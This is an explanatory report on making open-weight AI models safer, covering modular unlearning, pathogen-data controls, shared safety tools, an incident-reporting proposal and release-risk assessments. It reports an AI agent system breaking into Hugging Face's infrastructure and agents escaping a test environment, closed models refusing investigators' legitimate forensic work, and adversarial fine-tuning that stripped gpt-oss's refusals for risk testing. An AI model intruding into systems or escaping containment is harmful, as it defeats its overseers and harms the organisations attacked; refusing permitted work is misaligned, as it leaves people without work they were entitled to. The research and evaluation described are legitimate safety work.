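The researchers first tried the method on children's stories, with a model of 26 million weights. They treated four of 48 topics, such as aliens, as removable. Deleting the module for a topic had almost the same effect as training a separate model without stories on that topic. They then trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Its training data included about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million for each sensitive subject. A single training run produced versions that closely matched five separately filtered models.

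Roland and colleagues measured the effect by comparing each model with one trained on all the data. A "compute ratio" of 0.5 in virology means that the model predicts virology text only as well as the comparison model did halfway through its training. By this measure, removal became more effective as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But after removal, the larger models still predicted virology text better than the smaller ones, and this absolute performance matters more for judging danger.

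The models also resisted attempts to restore the deleted knowledge through further training about as well as filtered models did. A method that suppressed knowledge after training failed this test. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. In that test, the filter treated unlabelled text as harmless and let some hazardous text through, while GRAM's relevant module could still absorb much of that text.

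GRAM could let a developer publish a model's general weights and give the virology module only to approved laboratories. To protect the public version, the developer would have to leave the module out of the download, since anyone with the complete file could keep it switched on. A laboratory could also leak its copy. The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into a chatbot, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its products. The largest model tested with GRAM was far smaller than leading open-weight models. Amodei nevertheless mentioned the research as one of the promising ways to make open-weight models safer.

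### Pathogen data and tiered access

Some biology models learn from genetic sequences instead of text, and their developers have already kept hazardous data out of the training sets. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, released Evo 2 in 2025 with its weights, code and training data. It had excluded from that data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. As intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. EvolutionaryScale took a similar precaution with the open version of its protein model ESM3, removing data on viruses and certain dangerous organisms.

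These exclusions may be easier to reverse than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because scientists have shared many viral genomes in public databases for decades. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), researchers trained Evo 2 further on viral sequences and restored some of its ability to make predictions about viruses it had not seen, though it did only modestly better than chance on one of the more worrying tasks. Leaving out pathogen data therefore makes misuse somewhat harder, but it protects less when a replacement dataset is publicly available.

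There is a case for controlling the most hazardous data as well as the models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article published in *Science* in 2026, proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most biological data would remain open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could help a model connect a pathogen's genetic sequence with dangerous properties, such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers could still use this data under supervision.

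Tiered access already exists on a small scale. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers did not publish the text they had filtered out, and they require anyone who wants their collection of threat-related papers to apply for it. Medical research has larger examples in dbGaP, a US archive of genetic studies, and UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers. Both vet applicants before sharing sensitive records. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar system for the most capable open-weight models, with downloads for approved researchers and protected environments where others could use a model without receiving its weights.

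Medical archives mainly protect patients' privacy, so their methods may not be strict enough for data that could contribute to a biological attack. Controls would also hinder defenders. A small laboratory studying an outbreak might wait weeks for approval, and researchers in poorer countries could find it harder to qualify. Someone would also have to decide which data is hazardous and persuade archives in different countries to apply the same rules, since one unrestricted copy would defeat the controls. The proposal is most practical for experiments with unpublished results.

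## Shared safety tools and incident reporting

AI companies that compete over models often build safety tools together, and governments and non-profits join them. They share programs for testing models, software for moderating messages, and security guidance, and one new proposal would have them share confidential incident reports. Most of this work applies to closed models as much as open ones.

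### Why competitors share safety tools

The most obvious reason to share safety tools is cost. To test whether a model can complete a long task on a computer, a laboratory needs a program that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands in an isolated environment, records each step and scores the result. If ten laboratories each write their own program, each pays for the same work and makes its own mistakes. A slightly better test program rarely wins customers, so a company gives up little by publishing its own. Online platforms have a further reason to cooperate, because a user banned from one for abuse can move to another.

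Shared tools also make results easier to compare because they remove some of the differences in prompt wording and grading that can shift a model's score. Testers can still choose different settings, such as how many attempts the model gets.

A widely used safety tool can also set a norm. Buyers and regulators start asking for results in its categories, and developers fix the problems it measures before the ones it leaves out. Its maintainers therefore have some influence over what the industry means by "safe".

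### Five established projects

| Project | What it provides | Who controls it | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Software for running tests on models | UK AI Security Institute | Government institutes, AI laboratories, researchers |
| ROOST | Moderation software | An independent non-profit | Online platforms |
| AILuminate | Safety grades for chatbots | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Developers and business customers |
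| Coalition for Secure AI | Security guidance | Member companies, under a standards body | Corporate security teams |
| Safetensors | A file format for weights | Hugging Face, which has offered it to the PyTorch Foundation | Most people who publish or download open models |

The UK AI Security Institute published Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024 under the MIT licence. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Because these parts are separate, a researcher can change the model without changing the rest. Outsiders have contributed many ready-made tests, but the institute decides what goes into the main program. METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, switched to Inspect in early 2026 from software it had written itself. This is strong evidence of adoption,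 since METR's own software already worked.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) began in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several charitable foundations. It provides free moderation software for platforms that can't afford to build their own. It also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight moderation models that OpenAI released that October. These models read a platform's written rules along with each message and reason about whether the message breaks them, whereas an ordinary moderation model learns a fixed set of rules from labelled examples. A gaming forum could therefore ban discussion of a new cheat by editing its rules, without training a model. OpenAI acknowledged that this approach is slower than ordinary moderation, and that a model trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

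MLCommons, the consortium behind the Croissant format for describing datasets, launched the AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and hate, and uses other models to judge the answers. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Most of the grades compare a chatbot with a reference based on openly available models. "Good" means roughly as many unsafe answers as the reference, "Very Good" means fewer than half as many, and "Excellent" means unsafe answers to under 0.1% of prompts. No system earned "Excellent" in the first round. Only OLMo, which Ai2 had built for research and not as a consumer product, was graded "Poor".

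The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) writes guidance rather than tests. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others founded it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a technical standards body. CoSAI lists an IBM employee and an Anthropic employee as co-chairs of its technical steering committee. One of its working groups extends existing software security frameworks to AI, for example to help companies check where a third party's model came from. Adoption of such guidance is hard to measure because a company's public endorsement, or lack of one, doesn't show whether it follows the guidance.

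Safetensors, a file format that keeps hidden programs out of model weights, has probably changed more people's behaviour than the other four. Each file opens with a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each table of weights, and the rest is numbers. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside security audit in 2023, which found no serious flaw that would let a file run a hidden program. The format cannot show whether someone trained the model to misbehave. Hugging Face has offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. If the foundation took over the format, Hugging Face's new owner could not change it alone.

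### The Hugging Face intrusion and the case for open defences

When Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, it based its main argument on a security failure earlier that month. An AI agent system had broken into part of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure, and Hugging Face had to work out what it had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), investigators first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands, to leading models through paid APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

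The disclosure did not name the closed models. Fortune (2026), citing a later Hugging Face account, reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which had "refused a large part of that work". The intruder had been running on OpenAI's models.

Supporters of open models soon drew a stronger conclusion from the attack than Hugging Face had. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published the day the alliance launched, claimed that the defenders could analyse the attack and fix the problem only because they had open models. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis. It lists the repairs separately, and they were conventional steps such as closing the original flaw and replacing passwords and access tokens. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

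Hugging Face concluded, convincingly, that security teams should choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. A closed developer could solve part of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing its safeguards for them, but those teams would still have to send confidential logs to another company during an emergency. These points don't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

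### From Nvidia's launch to the Linux Foundation

The alliance started with nearly 40 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face. By 4 August it had more than 120, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Amazon joined that day.

Members want to secure the whole AI agent, not only its model. An agent also has permissions, logs, a way to stop it, and a "harness", the software that lets the model use tools and take actions. Nvidia contributed a research framework for building harnesses that are easier to test and audit. Capital One published a tool that looks for security flaws in code, and Mistral released a model that classifies unsafe text and images.

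Other contributions on the list were not new. In 2024, Microsoft had published PyRIT, which automates attacks on a model to find its weaknesses, and Safetensors is older. The list is therefore better evidence that the members had useful tools to share than that the alliance caused anyone to build them.

Neither Nvidia's announcement nor the Linux Foundation's set out a charter, a governing board, a procedure for settling disagreements, or any requirements for members, such as publishing a tool or reporting a failure. Nvidia did ask governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and avoid blanket restrictions on them. The US government was considering restrictions at the time, so the alliance was a political campaign as well as a technical project.

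Security specialists raised other doubts in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, wanted the leading model developers to take part, and wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent takes an unauthorised action. Gene Moody of Action1 pointed out that people who run a model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls. John Strand, who owns a security testing firm, thought many such initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments stepped in.

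Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after the launch. The foundation promised neutral governance. It had already offered in July to be a neutral place for competitors to work together, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation*. The transfer addresses the objection that one chip maker owned the project, but it does not show who now makes the decisions. At the time of the move, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had an enrolment link and a call for contributions but no charter or list of board members.

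The move to a new home did not bring in OpenAI or Anthropic, the two best-known closed laboratories. The Stack reported in September that neither was a member. Dario Amodei had said that Anthropic stayed out because it feared people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety tests for all models. In late October, Nvidia's list of partners still lacked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, though it included Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025.

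These companies do take part in other shared security work, including some at the same foundation. OpenAI and Google belong to the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) set up in June to write criteria for testing AI systems. When the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, Anthropic's head of security explained why his company was investing in the work. Anthropic therefore seems to object to the alliance's position on open weights, not to working with rivals. A body that provides shared tools and also campaigns on a policy will have trouble recruiting companies that disagree with that policy.

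### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

Companies usually investigate AI failures in private, so others may repeat a mistake that someone has already understood. On 4 August the alliance published a draft plan to change this, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat were among the members that wrote it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited anyone to comment and suggest changes.

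SAFE would cover incidents and near misses involving open or closed systems. Its members could include model developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive gives the proposed deadlines, and THE Journal describes the evidence and the reviews.

Suppose that a software company's AI agent is reorganising a database and copies customer records to a server that it should not have been able to reach. If the company belonged to SAFE, it would go through roughly these steps:

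1. **Keep the evidence.** The company saves the agent's instructions, its actions and the versions of the model and safeguards in use. It also records which accounts the agent used, who approved its actions and when each event happened.
2. **Warn the people affected.** It has 72 hours to notify customers of a credible exposure of their data.
3. **Report to the exchange.** It has four business days to send SAFE a confidential report.
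4. **Review the failure.** The review covers the whole system, including human decisions and outside suppliers, and aims to learn from the failure instead of assigning blame. Perhaps a cloud provider had changed a network setting that the company was relying on.
5. **Publish a preliminary report.** The company has 30 days to do this, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".
6. **Share the remedy.** If several reports describe similar failures, SAFE can publish a test or a recommended configuration that other companies can copy. For an agent that reaches the wrong systems, one remedy is to block all network connections except those on an approved list.

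The last step of the plan is the most valuable, because a company can run a published test without learning whose failure inspired it. The fifth step is weaker because almost any serious incident has legal or security implications, and a company that judges these for itself could delay its report indefinitely.

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports about mistakes and hazards in US aviation. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once used that system to report that he had strayed into restricted airspace because another transmission had drowned out part of an instruction. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he explains that he was willing to report his error because the report went to NASA, a public body that cannot punish pilots and has no commercial interest in the result. Reporting promptly also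 gave him limited immunity from penalties.

SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The draft admits governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers", and Accascina found no international public institution in it. He thinks public bodies should help define what counts as an incident and distribute the lessons, but he does not want governments to run the exchange. He would keep reports confidential and make the lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company whose system failed could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

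Immunity is the harder problem. A reader who replied to Accascina doubted that legislators would offer it to AI companies after a summer of serious incidents. He added that air traffic controllers can see when an aircraft is in the wrong place even if the pilot doesn't report it, while outsiders often cannot see what a company's agent has done. Accascina agreed but said a common system of record would still be better than none.

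Another weakness of the comparison with aviation is that the NASA system does not handle accidents, which a separate US agency investigates with legal powers to obtain evidence. SAFE would cover both near misses and serious breaches without such powers. Voluntary reporting could work well for a harmless configuration error, which a company has little to lose by admitting, but a company facing lawsuits over a major breach would have much stronger reasons to disclose only what the law requires.

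SAFE's usefulness also depends on which companies join. If it had existed in July, Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion from its side, but OpenAI held the records of how its agents had escaped their test environment. Without OpenAI's cooperation, the exchange would have had only part of the evidence. SAFE was still a request for comments when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September, so nobody could yet judge how companies would behave under it.

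### Model Risk Bench

The alliance's members have made more progress on tests. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other alliance members. Infosecurity Magazine lists Cisco, Hugging Face, Scale AI and Reflection among the contributors. Anyone can download the tools from GitHub.

Nvidia and Microsoft first wrote the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy, a structured list of risks with a definition for each. Nvidia says Model Risk Bench covers areas including cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Companies worry about all of these when they put a model in front of staff or customers. Nvidia does not name biological weapons, the subject of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, as one of the areas.

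A bank that wanted to use an open-weight model could start by choosing the risks that concern it, such as leaks of account details, and running the relevant tests. It could then apply a remedy, such as a filter or further training on examples of safe behaviour, and repeat the tests to see whether it had worked. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控* reports that Cisco supplied tools for detecting personal information and tracing a model's origin, and that Goodfire, an interpretability company, is working with Nvidia on software to detect harmful intent in a model's internal activations.

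A developer can make a model look safe by training it to refuse almost everything, so a useful test must also include legitimate requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a separate benchmark, has more than 1,000 prompts designed to obtain help with subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. A model gets one score for dangerous answers and another for unnecessary refusals, and lower is better on both. Unnecessary refusals had hindered Hugging Face's investigators.

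Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has aligned its Safety Index with the new taxonomy and tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. This could spread Nvidia and Microsoft's definitions well beyond the alliance, because the index ranks closed models as well as open ones. Customers may judge a developer's product by the same list of risks even if the developer never downloads Model Risk Bench.

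Publishing both the tests and the remedies makes it easy to train a model on examples that resemble the test questions, which can raise its score without making it safer. The bank in the example could guard against this, much as MLCommons does, by writing its own questions and withholding them until the end.

### Evidence of adoption and conflicts of interest

The alliance's membership count of 120 is poor evidence that anyone uses its tools, since joining commits a company to very little. It is stronger evidence when an organisation drops its own software for a shared tool, as METR did for Inspect, or when a tool becomes the default for people who had no part in making it, as Safetensors did. In December, Model Risk Bench was too new for either kind of evidence. For SAFE, the best early sign would be an embarrassing report from a large member that leads other companies to change their systems.

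Nvidia sells the processors that run most open models and publishes models of its own, while Microsoft sells AI services to the businesses the taxonomy is meant for. Both benefit if customers believe that the right tools make open models manageable. They could also leave out a risk that their products handle badly, or define it so loosely that most models pass. The group that drafted SAFE is less varied than its list of names suggests, because IBM, another member of the alliance, owns Red Hat, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

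There are good reasons to involve these companies anyway. They see failures that outsiders never hear about, and they can pay engineers to maintain a test after the publicity has passed. Governments and universities would struggle to write realistic tests for business software without their help. Publication also limits how much a company can bias a test, because a critic can read the questions, add missing ones and run the full test on the company's own models.

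But outsiders can check a test more easily than they can change it. Someone who thinks the taxonomy omits an important risk can publish a rival version, but it will have little effect if buyers and rankings keep using the original. Inspect has an advantage here because it is maintained by a public institute that doesn't sell models, though a government has its own interests. AILuminate depends on industry members, but developers can't see the official prompts used to grade them, and no company received the top grade in the first round.

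Nvidia and Microsoft could make Model Risk Bench more credible by letting people outside the industry approve changes to the taxonomy and by having an independent group hold a secret set of questions. They could also publish unfavourable results for their own products. Nvidia could do this with its next open model, Nemotron 4 Super, which it plans to release in early 2027.

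## How developers decide whether to release weights

A developer can use shared tests to find out what a model does, but the decision to release its weights also depends on who might use the model, what they could already do without it, and what researchers and businesses would lose if it stayed private. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer has to make most of these judgements before release.

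### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, based on five years of releases: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable and fully open. Public debate often reduces these to a choice between open and closed. The table adapts the six levels by leaving out staged release, which is a matter of timing, and separating downloads that need approval from those open to everyone.

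| Release | What outsiders get | What the developer can no longer control |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most, selected examples of the model's output | Nothing |
| Hosted access | A website or app where they can question the model | Which requests people try |
| API access | A connection to their own software, and sometimes limited fine-tuning | What products people build around the model |
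| Gated weights | A copy of the model, after approval | Filters, monitoring and withdrawal |
| Open weights | A copy of the model, with no approval | Who receives it |
| Full publication | The weights, training data and code | Who can repeat or change the training |

Developers lose the most control when they move from API access to gated weights, because they can no longer close accounts or limit how fast people use the model. Solaiman calls download gates unreliable because approved users can pass the files on, though gates still make the files somewhat harder to get.

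A developer can also move through these levels gradually. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI also tried a gradual release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

A model's size also limits who can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who use a model this large will therefore rely on a company that hosts it, and that company could monitor them.

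### Marginal risk in six steps

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if the same instructions are on thousands of websites. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to develop a method for assessing how much risk an open-weight model adds to that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. The group included academics and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, companies with an interest in open release.

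Their framework has six steps, which they applied to two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to governments, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter photographs of celebrities or people they know |
| 2. Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already exist |
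| 3. Assess existing defences | Companies use several layers of security and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is too widespread to withdraw |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Many cases, since fine-tuned models make the images easy to produce |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Many models run on a phone or laptop, but platforms can act against specialised versions |
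| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk involving software flaws but considerable risk involving sexual images. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses without checking whether the same information is on Wikipedia. Such a study can't show how much of the danger comes from the model, though this doesn't prove that the danger is small.

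The framework helps people find where they disagree, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that it can't settle a release decision. It has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only dangers people have already identified.

The decision can also depend on what the new model is compared with. A new open-weight model may be no more capable than a closed one that anyone can pay to use. Releasing its weights adds little risk if the closed model's safeguards are easy to evade, but could add a lot if they work well. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want assessors to test those safeguards instead of assuming that they work.

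### How small increments add up

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous abilities. If the best model now scores 20% and each new one scores 4 points higher than the last, the best score will reach 60% after ten releases without any developer breaking the rule.

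Something similar has happened in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in this field in June 2026, completed an average of 11 steps of the simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 averaged 17 the following month, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept this objection in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and advise developers to review periodically whether the total risk has changed what they should release. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai. People who favour assessing marginal risk can reply that the method allows for such a review. Kapoor and colleagues expected the added risk to change as models and society's defences improved, so a finding from one year shouldn't justify a release in the next.

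A developer can also set a limit that stays fixed when competitors publish stronger models. This answers the objection in principle, provided the developer keeps to the limit when it becomes inconvenient. A developer may still argue that holding back achieves little if a rival will publish a similar model within weeks. That may be true for any one company, but if they all reason this way, nobody takes responsibility for the combined effect of their releases.

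### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI used a fixed limit and a comparison with existing models before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The limit came from its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars by retraining the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own training methods. Testing the model only as released would have revealed little, because attackers can retrain it.

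OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. It almost entirely stopped refusing them and kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer expert questions. They also had OpenAI's o3 model insert mistakes into laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in student competitions.

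The table compares this altered model with human experts in biology and, in cybersecurity, with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High". The figures come from Wallace and colleagues' paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Comparison | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts |
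| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | A strong expert: 63%; the experts' most common answers: 80% | Between the two |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | Median expert: 42% | Below |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | A strong expert: 36.4% | Below |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | o3 | 3 points below |
| Five simulated network attacks, without hints | o3: none completed | None completed |

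OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model hadn't reached "High" in either field. The biology conclusion depends heavily on the tests of laboratory procedures, because the model matched or beat many experts on written questions.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own tests and found that, with web browsing, the altered version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, another open-weight model. But while OpenAI was still testing, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to its internal comparisons and found that on most biology tests, some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss was unlikely to significantly advance the abilities of open-weight models.

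The baseline moved during the project because competitors published better models. This strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although the model itself was no safer. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering absolute risk, in case a series of releases reaches a dangerous level without any sudden jump.

Their comparisons have other weaknesses. They didn't retrain the rival models for harm, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Their biology tests, however, used a version of o3 that was trained not to refuse and was never available to the public, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards. If the real safeguards stopped most attackers, an open-weight model slightly weaker than o3 could still give them capabilities they didn't have.

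### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*.

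OpenAI added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test. It also created the test on unpublished procedures, because published ones might have been in a model's training data. For that test, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used and described what would happen if someone did a step wrong.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and choose the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little further improvement.
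- They wanted OpenAI to stop using the test on published procedures to judge whether a model had reached "High", because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- They wanted a comparison in which closed models scored zero on questions they refused. OpenAI replied that closed models had rarely refused these questions.

The dispute over published procedures matters most because that test was one of the main reasons for placing gpt-oss below "High". The new test gave the same result, which makes the conclusion more convincing. The third recommendation would have brought the comparison closer to what the public could obtain from closed models, but it would have changed little if OpenAI was right about refusals.

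The reviewers advised on how to measure the risk, and OpenAI decided whether it was acceptable. Readers can still see what the reviewers asked for, what OpenAI refused, and why.

### Safety evidence for the open releases of 2026

A year later, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3. Neither sells models, so they had less reason than OpenAI to want a favourable result. But their evidence was less thorough than OpenAI's in one respect. They tested the model before its weights were public, so their results don't show what an attacker could achieve by retraining it.

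UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, using an attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and they concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. Four closed models had already completed the same attack, and the best succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 therefore added no new ability, but the developers of closed models can block a customer who attempts such an attack.

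The results may have had little influence on the release. Moonshot had already named a date for publishing the weights and had a commercial reason to keep to it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing power. Other companies could run the model on their own machines once the weights were public. Moonshot released the weights as planned, along with a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

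An independent audit, Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), followed on 10 August. It covered subjects including honesty, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and knowledge that people could misuse. Agarwal compared Moonshot's hosted service with a copy of the official weights run by another company. This comparison is useful because a hosted model may behave well only thanks to a separate filter. But Moonshot's version had both a filter and step-by-step reasoning, while the other had neither, so a difference in their answers wouldn't show which was responsible.

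Agarwal also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only as one of three comparison models, so the audit wasn't a full safety assessment of it. DeepSeek had put its earlier R1 model through peer review at *Nature*, which published the paper about eight months after the weights came out. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice. Peer review lets experts question a developer's claims, but a review this slow can't inform a release decision.

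Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. On 14 August it announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and would first give access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). It also published a list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. The 2024 finding that open-weight models add little cybersecurity risk now needs reassessing.

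*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks and released the weights after the two weeks of testing. The delay gave defenders a short head start. Solaiman thought substantial research between release stages generally takes several weeks and sometimes years. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use those companies' most capable models for hacking.

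The three releases with the most detailed accounts compare as follows:

| Model | Who tested it before release | Retrained for harm? | Level that would have stopped release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI and SecureBio | Yes | OpenAI's "High" level |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | No | None in their assessment |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai and its security partners | Not stated | None in Tse and colleagues' account |

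The most important difference, shown in the last column, is whether the developer stated a limit. Without one, outsiders can learn how capable a model is but can't tell whether any result would have led the developer to keep it private.

Outsiders can produce much of the evidence about fully open models after release, as when researchers traced OLMo 2's harmful answers to its training data. Such work comes too late to inform the release decision. Developers also have trouble finding out what happens to their models after release. Tse and colleagues note that Meta, in its policy on advanced AI, admits that methods for monitoring open-weight models are underdeveloped.

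### Dividing duties along the chain

In 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, published guidance on how to share the work of reducing risk. It distinguishes the developers who provide a model, the people who adapt it, the services that host it and the companies that build applications on it. According to Tse and colleagues, it assigns responsibilities to all four because each can do things the others can't.

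Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Moonshot's Kimi K3 to answer legal questions and uploads the result to Hugging Face, where a law firm finds it and uses it to build a chatbot for clients. Moonshot could test the original model and publish its known faults. The start-up would need to repeat the safety tests, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face could require documentation and remove the model if someone reported a serious problem. The law firm could filter questions and answers, and only it would see how clients used the chatbot.

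This division of duties works well for accidents, because everyone in the example wants the chatbot to work as intended, but it does much less against deliberate misuse. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with as much money and expertise as a model developer. They point out that once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users only have to download it. Such a team won't carry out its duties, which leaves the hosting service to intervene. Hugging Face's handling of the models banned from Civitai suggests that hosts may be slow to do so.

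The law hasn't fully settled who is responsible for harmful modifications to a model, and Tse and colleagues treat the question as open. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Most fine-tuning probably doesn't change a model that much.

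### Chinese frameworks for open release

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a norm on releasing weights would have little effect unless they followed it. The Wire China reports that at a conference in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for people to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and warned about how fast AI was advancing.

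China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, addresses open models in its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security duties. These recommendations cover how to release a model responsibly, but not when a developer should withhold one.

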